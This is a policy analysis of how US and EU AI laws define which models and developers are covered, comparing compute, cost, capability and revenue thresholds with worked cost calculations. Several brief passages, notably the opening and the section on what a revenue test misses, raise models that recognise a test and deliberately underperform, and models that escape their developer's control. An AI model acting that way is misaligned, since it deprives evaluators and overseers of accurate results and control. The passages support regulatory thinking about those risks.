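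A secret government benchmark deals with part of this problem. The developer hasn't seen the questions, so it can't train a model to fail them, and it doesn't choose the prompts. But it still chooses which version of the model to submit, and the model might recognise the test and perform below its real ability.

Secrecy makes planning harder because developers can't work out for themselves how close their models are to the threshold. Tech Policy Press proposes that the government keep its red-team benchmarks classified but publish a screen based on compute or capability and update it over time. Developers could then tell whether to expect a review without learning what is in the test.

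Testing late gives a more accurate result but leaves less time to act on it. Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to release as possible, which is sensible because further training can add abilities. But by then the developer may have been using the model internally for weeks. A review just before release comes too late if the main danger is that someone will steal the weights or that the model will evade its developer's control.

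### Whether capability can trigger a legal duty

A capability test can create a legal duty if an authority finds that a model meets the test, informs the developer, and applies the duty from that date. The EU does this when the Commission designates a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

It is much harder to base duties on capability if they begin before training, because developers can then only forecast what a model will be able to do, and two careful developers can make different forecasts. SB 1047 originally included a capability test of this kind, but amendments removed it within five months. If a legislature wants a developer to secure its weights or write a safety protocol before the first training run, it needs a test that the developer can apply to its plans.

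A compulsory capability test also needs a rule about who must take it, and that rule can't depend on a result nobody has yet. Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by making participation voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline or if the criteria are too narrow. The president probably couldn't have gone much further alone. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory licensing scheme without relying on an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

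Congress could require every developer above a certain amount of compute or spending to submit its models to the test, and place heavier duties on those whose models proved dangerous. The heavier duties would then depend on what a model can do, but the duty to take the test would still depend on compute or spending, which the developer could measure beforehand.

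## The cost test in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

In June 2024, Senator Wiener added a $100 million cost condition to SB 1047. To be covered, a model trained from scratch had to exceed both that amount and the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required the developer to reasonably assess the cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The $100 million threshold would have risen with California's consumer price index every year from 2026. Because the price was fixed at the start, a fall in prices during training couldn't have changed a model's status.

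### Reassurance for startups and open-source developers

Startups, their investors and open-source developers pressed for a narrower bill, though none of them seems to have proposed the cost test. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) described the test as his own response to the worry that the bill would accidentally cover startups. He complained that neither Y Combinator nor a16z had sent him a detailed proposal.

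When Wiener announced the cost condition at a town hall meeting, he said "we're not looking to cover startups", according to *Wiener*, Transformer's news report on the event. His office had said earlier, in a statement published by the California State Senate, that training any model with more than 10^26 operations would cost over $100 million anyway. If that was right, the condition excluded nobody at first and only guaranteed what Wiener had already promised.

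As Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains, open-source developers and other critics also feared that the bill would discourage companies like Meta from releasing open-weight models. Many startups build on these models because they can't afford to train their own. The cost condition helped people who build their own models on small budgets, but it did little for Meta, which could afford to spend over $100 million on one model. Startups could therefore still lose access to the models they relied on. Wiener separately addressed part of that problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls.

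In a letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even young AI companies routinely have higher training costs. As evidence, it cited several startups that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But a startup that raises $150 million also has to pay for staff, data and experiments, so it probably can't spend $100 million on computing for a single model.

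a16z made a better argument a year later in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner there, said that a few people with doctorates can now raise over $100 million and spend much of it on computing without a lawyer on staff. A company that spends heavily on computing has money, but it may not have anyone to write a safety protocol. Wiener's supporters could reply that a company with $100 million for computing can afford to hire someone to write one.

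### The two cost tests in New York

The first RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it (Senate print S. 6953-B), applied the $100 million figure to both the compute cost of an ordinary frontier model and the developer's total compute spending on frontier models.

The developer test added very little, because anyone who had trained one ordinary frontier model had already spent more than $100 million on it, at least at market prices. A developer's total spending could matter only if all its frontier models were distilled, because distilled models had a much lower cost threshold.

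Summaries of the RAISE Act contradict one another because some describe an earlier version. Cooley, for instance, says the original law required annual audits and covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Both provisions are in the earlier New York State Senate version, S. 6953-A, but neither is in the text that passed.

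The earlier version calculates compute cost from the computing used "in training a model", while the version that passed counts only "the final training run". Both use average published prices for cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, and neither adjusts the $100 million threshold for inflation.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a developer has to convert operations into chip-hours before it can apply a price. Take Nvidia's H100, one of the most widely used AI chips, which has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation:

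Operations per chip-hour = 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18

Chip-hours for 10^26 operations = 10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million

Cost at $2 an hour = 70 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

The cost is below $100 million if the rental price is below about $1.42 an hour. Using a newer chip or less precise arithmetic changes the result a great deal. The table adds Nvidia's later B200, which has a peak of roughly 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The calculations assume that both chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and that utilisation stays at 40 per cent.

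| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour | Price at which the cost is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $140 million | $281 million | $1.42 |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $70 million | $140 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $62 million | $123 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $31 million | $62 million | $6.48 |

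Newer chips usually cost more to rent. But a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so each operation is cheaper unless the B200 costs more than 2.3 times as much per hour. Switching to 8-bit numbers halves the cost, so a developer could switch to get below $100 million.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the AI commentator Zvi cites a rough calculation by Clark that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chip. He expected the price to fall below $100 million in 2024. If the $70 million estimate was right, Wiener's office was wrong to say that every model above 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million, and the new cost condition excluded some of those models from the start.

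Rental prices also vary between providers. If half the H100s on the market rent for $2 an hour and half for $4, the average is $3 and the training run costs about $211 million. Neither law specifies whether to average over all chips or only the kind the developer uses. Averaging over all chips would raise the calculated cost for a developer with the newest ones, because older chips cost more per operation.

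Utilisation also affects the cost, and neither law sets a figure for it. Suppose H100s rent for $1.25 an hour. A developer that achieves 40 per cent utilisation can perform 10^26 operations for $88 million, while one at 30 per cent needs $117 million. If both use the same number of operations, slightly over 10^26, and calculate the cost from their own chip-hours, either law would cover only the less efficient developer.

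### Why coverage shifts to larger runs

A model was covered only if it passed both the compute test and the cost test. While 10^26 operations cost $140 million, any model above the compute threshold also passed the cost test. Once they cost less than $100 million, a model could exceed the compute threshold and still cost too little to be covered. Zvi wrote that the 10^26 requirement was effectively "dead" and that the $100 million threshold had replaced it.

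The smallest covered training run grows as computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $62 million, a developer needs about 1.6 × 10^26 to reach the $100 million threshold. At $31 million, it needs about 3.2 × 10^26, and at $10 million it needs 10^27, ten times the bill's compute threshold.

Indexing the $100 million to inflation would have raised this level slightly further. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, the threshold would have reached about $134 million after ten years, a small change compared with the fall in computing prices. New York's fixed figure would have fallen in real terms, but much too slowly to offset cheaper computing.

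Starting in 2027, California's bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, but not the dollar amounts. Once cost had become the harder test to meet, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would have covered no additional models, because a model would still have had to cost $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, that the legislature itself might have to change the cost threshold if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous.

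### Whether coverage should follow cost

There is a good case for letting the level rise. Appenzeller calls any fixed number of operations "a time bomb", because a single chip will eventually be able to do what now takes a data centre, and the law would then cover hobbyists. A cost condition prevents this. According to the committee's analysis, models trained with 10^26 operations might also turn out to be harmless. In that case, a regulator would waste time on them once models at 10^27 and above existed.

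Zvi disliked the amendment but hoped it would make little practical difference. He expected the largest developers to spend far more than $100 million on a model, so a model too cheap for the law to cover would usually be weaker than one already trained. Under this argument, dangerous abilities should appear first in the expensive models, and the tests the law requires of their developers would give early warning.

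But an early warning doesn't stop anyone from building a cheaper model that is just as dangerous. Supporters of the similar-performance clause had made this point when arguing for wider coverage. If one company trains a dangerous model for $150 million and another matches it two years later for $15 million, the second company has no duties under the law, even though the danger is already known.

Opponents of the bill called the same gap unfair. In a joint letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), staff from several policy groups argued that a company above the threshold would face regulation "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a similar model six months later and face none. A 10 per cent fall in prices could produce this result, since a run that cost $105 million in January would cost $94.5 million in July, below the threshold.

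"In perpetuity" is an exaggeration, because SB 1047's duties applied to particular models. The first company could also have trained its next model for $94.5 million and had no duties for that one. But treating the two companies' models differently is hard to defend on safety grounds, since they can do the same things.

The cost condition makes most sense if society can adapt to dangerous abilities before models that have them become cheap to train. SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirements were a good reason to exempt small developers, but the bill gave no official the power to extend it to a dangerous model that was cheap to train. The legislature would have had to act again in time to cover such a model.

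### Applying the test to difficult cases

A company that owns its chips might spend the equivalent of $1 an hour on an H100 that rents for $2. Performing 10^26 operations would then cost it $70 million, but the cost under both laws would have been $140 million, because they used market prices. New York's wording is slightly less clear because it refers to the cost "incurred to pay for compute", which sounds like actual spending. But it also says to calculate that cost from published prices, so the market price probably applies. If a company designs its own chips and nobody rents them out, there is no market price, and the company would have to use the price of a comparable chip.

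Because the test uses market prices, a company also can't avoid coverage by negotiating a discount or getting free computing from an investor. Discounts could still lower the average price, though. New York specified *published* prices, while California referred only to *market* prices, which might include private deals. If the published average is $2 an hour but customers pay $1.30 on average, 10^26 operations on H100s cost $140 million by New York's method and could cost $91 million by California's. A model just above the compute threshold would then be a frontier model in New York but not be covered by SB 1047.

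The cost test was harder to apply when one model took several training runs. Midha (2024), a partner at a16z, asked in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* whether training cost included earlier runs, researchers' salaries, data and human feedback, and whether someone who fine-tunes a model has to add the cost of the original. These were reasonable questions about "training costs" in general, but the bill's wording settled some of them. It priced a quantity of computing power, so salaries and data purchases didn't count. It didn't clearly say how to treat an abandoned run.

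The first RAISE Act did exclude the cost of abandoned runs. If a developer spends $70 million on a run that fails and $80 million on the one that produces the model, only the $80 million counts and the model isn't a frontier model. But the phrase "the final training run" is hard to apply to a model trained in stages. If a developer spends $300 million on pre-training and then $20 million on reinforcement learning, the final run, read literally, cost only $20 million. A court would probably treat all the stages that produced the finished model as one run, because the literal reading would exclude almost every leading model.

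A developer may also train a model for longer than it planned. Suppose it plans a $95 million run, likes the results and continues until the cost reaches $110 million. The model would have become a covered model under SB 1047 partway through, but the bill would have required a safety protocol before training began. A careful company planning to spend $95 million would therefore have written one anyway.

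A developer can avoid the cost test more easily by splitting its spending between models than between companies. If two subsidiaries each pay $60 million towards the same model, the model still costs $120 million, and SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both defined a "person" to include a group acting in concert. But a company that trains three separate models for $90 million each has no frontier model under the first RAISE Act. Its $270 million doesn't count towards the developer's total either, because that total includes only spending on frontier models.

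This also answers two of a16z's objections to the New York bill. Appenzeller asked what would happen if two companies that had each spent $55 million merged, but a company that has spent only that much can't have trained an ordinary frontier model. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, pointed out that the total had no time limit, so every startup would eventually reach it. But a startup could spend $20 million a year on smaller models forever without getting closer to the threshold.

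Appenzeller's outsourcing example is harder to address. A large company could pay a foreign firm to train a model and release it openly, then build on the model while saying it doesn't know what the training cost. Under New York's act, a company that acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model became its large developer. An open release wouldn't transfer all those rights, so the state would have had to show that the two companies were acting in concert.

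### Why New York gave up the cost test

Governor Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). That text identified large developers by their revenue, so accepting it meant giving up the cost test. Her objection that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" could apply to that test, since the bill left much of the calculation to developers, but her public comments didn't single it out. Consistency with California is the more likely reason for dropping the test.

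The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had wanted to keep the cost test. City & State explains that many AI developers have large investments but little or no revenue, and that a cost test would also have covered more foreign companies, including Chinese ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to train models on a large scale without selling anything.

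The sponsors lost on this point but won others, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

Before the signing, industry groups pressed for changes or a veto. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that Clark, of Anthropic, called the bill "a real risk to smaller companies". That is hard to accept as a complaint about coverage, because the cost tests were aimed at companies that spend over $100 million on computing for one model. After the signing, the trade group Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". a16z preferred a revenue test to a cost test because a company with high revenue has a product on the market and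 money for compliance.

City & State says losing the cost test weakened the act, which is true for developers with powerful models and little revenue. But the amendment also removed the $100 million condition from the definition of a frontier model. A startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million therefore has the lighter duties under the amended act, whereas the first act didn't cover it.

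The cost tests may have been in force briefly. The first act was due to take effect around 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law, and Hochul didn't sign the replacement until 27 March.

The FRONTIER Act, a later bill now before Congress, also includes a spending test. It is based on "AI-related development expenditures", according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, which had criticised an earlier federal draft for exempting well-funded developers with no revenue. The bill's test appears broader than New York's, which counted only the computing cost of a final training run.

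## The revenue test and the move from models to developers

Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, coverage depended partly on what a model cost to train. California's SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead. Training compute still determines whether a developer has any duties under the law, but developers with revenue above a set threshold have more of them.

### What each tier has to do

SB 53 divides frontier developers into two tiers at $500 million in gross revenue for the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The upper tier is meant to contain "well-resourced frontier developers", according to the statutory language quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's obligations apply only to that tier.

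| Duty or penalty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Yes, with basic facts | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Don't retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
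| Write, publish and follow a risk framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A smaller developer's transparency report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

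SB 53 doesn't require a start-up to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the start-up runs the test anyway and gets a worrying result, it doesn't have to publish that result. The law does protect safety staff from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state Attorney General.

The penalty clause, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) reproduces, applies to "a large frontier developer". A smaller developer that conceals a safety incident breaks the law, but the state would need another statute to fine it. Smaller developers' duties are therefore weaker than they appear.

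### How the revenue line reached $500 million

In the version of SB 53 dated 8 July 2025, its duties applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition had no revenue test. According to the bill's findings, the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers", who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their models.

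At its hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a $100 million revenue test, and Senator Wiener agreed. The same amendments deleted the finding about highly resourced developers. The committee wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It also cited *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues for Governor Newsom's working group. The report advises against using training compute alone.

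The $100 million figure came from the AI developer Anthropic. Nine days before the hearing, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested two example thresholds for developers: annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. The company invited start-ups to comment on the numbers. The committee used the revenue figure but not the spending figure, which left out developers that spend heavily before they sell anything.

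By 5 September, Wiener had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and created the two tiers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says these and other changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, but it doesn't attribute the new figure to anyone. It describes all the changes as narrowing the bill, although the new lower tier also gave duties to developers that the July amendments had exempted. The table shows the effect on a developer with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations.

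| Developer's annual revenue | 8 July version | After the July amendments | 5 September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The September version also reduced the number of models that developers had to report on, by limiting the duties to models above 10^26 operations. Until then, a large developer's safety protocol could cover foundation models of any size, and the developer had to explain how it decided which ones to leave out. Now, if a company with a very large model also trains a smaller one from scratch using 3 × 10^25 operations, it doesn't need a transparency report for the smaller one. The law encourages developers to report safety incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

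This is surprising given Newsom's veto of SB 1047, when he wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones that bill covered, or more so. SB 53 also leaves those models out, and it exempts many developers of large models from its main duties. But its duties are much lighter than SB 1047's, so covering the wrong developers does less harm.

Not all the opponents wanted a revenue test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size" because small companies could also build dangerous models. Wider coverage would also have placed their larger members' smaller competitors under the same rules. Their letter said the September bill applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but the bill also had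 a lower tier.

### What New York copied and what it kept

New York adopted the same two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, when it replaced the cost tests in the first RAISE Act. Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026 and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

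The amended act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. California's definitions contain no similar limit. MultiState suggests that New York's wording may help the state answer legal challenges. US states have limited power to regulate business that takes place entirely elsewhere, so requiring a local connection is useful.

New York's territorial limit excludes very few public products, because a chatbot that people in New York can use online is operating there, at least in part. The limit matters more for unreleased models. If a company trains a model in California and lets only its Californian staff use it, New York's act probably doesn't cover that model, but SB 53 would require a large developer to send California summaries of the risks from that internal use.

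New York also exempts academic research. Big universities often take in far more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If that income counts as gross revenue, a university that trained a model with 10^26 operations could be a large frontier developer in California, with the same duties as a major technology company. New York's exemption avoids that result for research, although few universities could afford a training run that large.

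New York's revenue test also affects who pays for enforcement. According to MultiState, the state will charge large frontier developers to fund its oversight.

### The argument for regulating the developer

A legislature might use a revenue test only to spare small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that laws on frontier AI should apply mainly to companies rather than models. The California Report supports some of their premises but disagrees with them about tests for developers.

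The California Report argues that a law's thresholds should match its purpose, and sorts thresholds into four types, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's capabilities, and its effect on society. A revenue or staffing limit makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, while a capability test suits a law against misuse. American law already uses both size limits and product tests. For example, banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra federal scrutiny, and the limit on lead in children's products depends on a laboratory test.

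Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to find and investigate new risks at the frontier before anyone fully understands them. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide for that purpose. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, performs better on many tasks when it has more time to work on an answer, which takes computation after training. A few months later, the smaller o3-mini matched the full o1 in mathematics and coding, although it was probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The California Report lists the same shift towards computation after training among its reasons for not using compute alone.

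SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning, which deals with only part of this problem. It doesn't count the computation a finished model uses to answer questions or combine the totals of separate models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dozens of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took little computation to train.

Some risks also come from how a company works. A company might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, for instance if one is very good at acting independently and the other can give detailed information about biological weapons. A regulator that examines each released model separately could miss all of these risks.

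Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank makes a mistake, so American regulators supervise the bank itself as well as what it sells. Drugs are easier to approve one by one because a manufacturer's later actions usually don't make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. AI is closer to banking when a company runs a model on its own servers and keeps changing it. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer can't control copies people have already downloaded.

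Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would also spare regulators from having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one must say how large a change makes a model new. Under their approach, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangers it had found, and report important decisions in between.

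SB 53 keeps this problem, since it requires a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. To address it, the law makes large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. This approach is flexible, but two companies could make the same change and only one might publish a report.

The last premise is that companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update a company test less often. This is probably true of the list of leading companies, but their finances can change quickly. R&D World reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $10.9 billion for the second. Any fixed dollar amount may therefore need revising as the industry grows. Adding a compute test does, however, keep a law from covering every successful software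 company.

Even if all these premises are right, they don't lead to a revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That spending shows how much AI development a company is doing, whereas its revenue may have little to do with AI.

They also discuss a possible intermediate step, which combines a test for models with duties for the whole company. SB 53 is close to that design. It applies only to developers that have a large model, but a large developer's framework must describe its internal governance, its security for unreleased weights and its own use of its models. The framework still concerns only frontier models, so it need not cover a small model that becomes dangerous when combined with a large one.

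### What a revenue test misses

Revenue doesn't measure a model's capability or danger, so two companies can train equally dangerous models and have very different duties because one has more revenue. Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the compute threshold already limits the law to powerful models, and that revenue only shows which companies can afford the paperwork. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic also argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models.

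The reply is reasonable for small companies in general but weaker for those in SB 53's lower tier. A developer is in that tier only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It has already found the money for that training run, and a short risk framework would cost little by comparison.

The California Report warns that tests based on a developer's size can leave out small companies with influential models and include big companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. SB 53's compute threshold mostly avoids the second problem.

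The report's example of a small company with an influential model is DeepSeek, and the trade groups repeated it in their letter. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The original training run behind DeepSeek's R1 used about a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Later training added to R1's total, but it would have needed about 30 times as much computation as the original run to reach the threshold. SB 53 would therefore leave R1 out even without a revenue test. R1 illustrates the weakness of the compute threshold, but it doesn't show that the revenue test excludes dangerous models.

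Investors' money isn't revenue, so a laboratory can raise billions of dollars, train a model above 10^26 operations and stay in the lower tier as long as it sells little. Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory that the RAISE Act's sponsors worried about, may be an example. It hasn't published its training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a frontier developer. If it is, it has none of the framework duties and doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases a model.

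The biggest gap in the revenue test is that it leaves out laboratories with no customers, even though some of the most serious risks can arise before a company releases anything. Someone could steal the model, or it could escape its developer's control. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage the risks of internal use, but that requirement doesn't reach a laboratory with no revenue, which may use its best model only internally. If the committee had adopted Anthropic's $1 billion spending figure as an alternative to the revenue test, a laboratory that spent that much would have been covered.

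In Congress, the FRONTIER Act's spending test means that the bill doesn't simply copy the pair of tests in California and New York.

The revenue test also lags behind a developer's growth, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a frontier developer earns $100 million in the first quarter of 2026 and doubles its revenue every quarter, slightly slower than the growth R&D World reports for Anthropic. It passes $500 million for the year in mid-August and earns $800 million in the last quarter, but has only the basic duties until 1 January 2027. If a company passed $500 million in January, the additional duties would not apply for almost a year.

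In return, every company can work out on 1 January which tier it belongs to for the year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test reduces the delay by including planned spending, but a regulator would have to rely on budgets that companies can change.

Outsiders can also have trouble checking a company's revenue. Publicly traded companies publish audited accounts, but many AI start-ups are private and don't. The California Report recommends considering whether outsiders can verify a threshold, because a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. A private company with revenue near $500 million may keep both its revenue and its compute figures secret.

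Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a more fundamental limit to regulating only the largest developers. If models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons, many companies the law doesn't cover could build such models. They admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need special rules because new kinds of danger would appear at those companies first.

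### Applying the tests to particular companies

The leading American developers are the easy cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US companies building frontier systems at five to ten. Anthropic said in its letter that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had safety frameworks before SB 53 passed. Those frameworks were voluntary, and the companies could have dropped them. SB 53 requires any of these companies in the upper tier to have a framework and lets the state fine the company for not following it.

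Google DeepMind also shows why the law counts affiliates' revenue. It is a research subsidiary of Alphabet, which earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from advertising. The definition of an affiliate in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through other companies. Google DeepMind therefore can't avoid the upper tier by having little revenue of its own, and Alphabet couldn't avoid it by moving its AI work into a new company.

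The test is less clear for a start-up with a rich investor. If a technology company owns 40 per cent of a start-up, the two are affiliates if the company controls the start-up, but the definition gives no percentage for control. A start-up could also keep its revenue down by selling through an independent reseller. If the reseller collects $900 million from customers and pays the start-up $300 million for the model, only the $300 million is the start-up's revenue. Few companies are likely to give up that much money just to avoid writing a framework, but some may use resellers for other reasons.

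Foreign developers of open-weight models can be in either tier. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, copying or modification, so publishing the weights counts. The revenue test includes money earned outside California and from businesses other than AI. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, earns over $100 billion a year, mainly from online shopping and cloud computing. It would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, even if it gave the model away.

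New York's law requires a local connection, but an open-weight model would meet that requirement as soon as someone ran a copy in the state, because it would then be operating there. Enforcing the law would be much harder, because neither California nor New York can easily collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

The EU has no revenue test. Its duties apply to any company that places a covered model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* contrasts the EU's duties for developers of certain models with California's framework requirement, which depends on the developer's revenue.

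The next table compares four developers under the state laws, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test and the EU Act. It assumes that the models have a connection with New York.

| Developer | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test | EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratory with no sales, $2 billion a year in AI research spending and a model at 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Covered | Presumed systemic risk, if it places the model on the EU market |
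| Subsidiary with the same spending and model, owned by a group with $300 billion in revenue | All duties | Covered | The same |
| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue, $300 million in AI research spending and a general-purpose model at 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | The same |
| DeepSeek, considering only V3 | Not covered | Covered only if it spends over $1 billion a year | Below the systemic-risk threshold, but the Commission could designate the model |

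The laboratory with no sales has the lighter duties in California as soon as it starts training. In the EU, it could argue that it has no duties if it keeps the model for research and never puts it on the market. A revenue test and a market test therefore have a similar weakness, because both lead to the least regulation for a company that builds a powerful model and doesn't sell it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that company even if it had no customers.

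## Whether the lines still select the intended models

A training-compute threshold selects the intended models only if compute predicts how capable a model is, capability predicts how dangerous it is, and models below the threshold are safe enough to leave out. All three conditions have become harder to check since 2023, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. For closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, almost every public compute figure is now an outsider's estimate.

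### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with at least 10^25 operations by June 2025. They came from 12 developers, including Mistral, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out that they had reached it. Its published total was still 33 in November 2026, which is almost certainly too low, since developers announced about two such models a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

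Epoch AI estimates training compute with the two standard formulas, based on parameters and data or on chips and training time. When a developer hasn't published enough for either, it fits a curve relating benchmark scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its scores. In tests on models with known totals, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the real figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

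As that error shows, estimating compute from a model's scores gives too high a figure if the developer trained the model unusually efficiently. Such estimates assume that compute predicts capability, so they can't be used to test whether it does. For eight of the 33 models, Epoch AI gave no figure and judged from their performance and their developers' resources that they were above the threshold.

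The margins in Epoch AI's main database are even wider. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. The list of 33 models puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold, but a later Epoch AI table puts it at 3.8 × 10^26, well above the threshold.

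Sources disagree about whether any model has reached 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets SB 53's threshold and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. The second claim is clearly wrong, because the size and training data Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B give 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the threshold.

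The first claim is almost certainly wrong too. Epoch AI estimates that at least three models are above 10^26: GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 4 is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26. The margins of error are wide enough that any one of these models could be below the threshold, but Brookings would be right only if Epoch AI had overestimated all three by a factor of at least 3.5. Brookings also says that five to eight companies currently fall under the law. That is hard to reconcile with its first claim, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model above 10^26.

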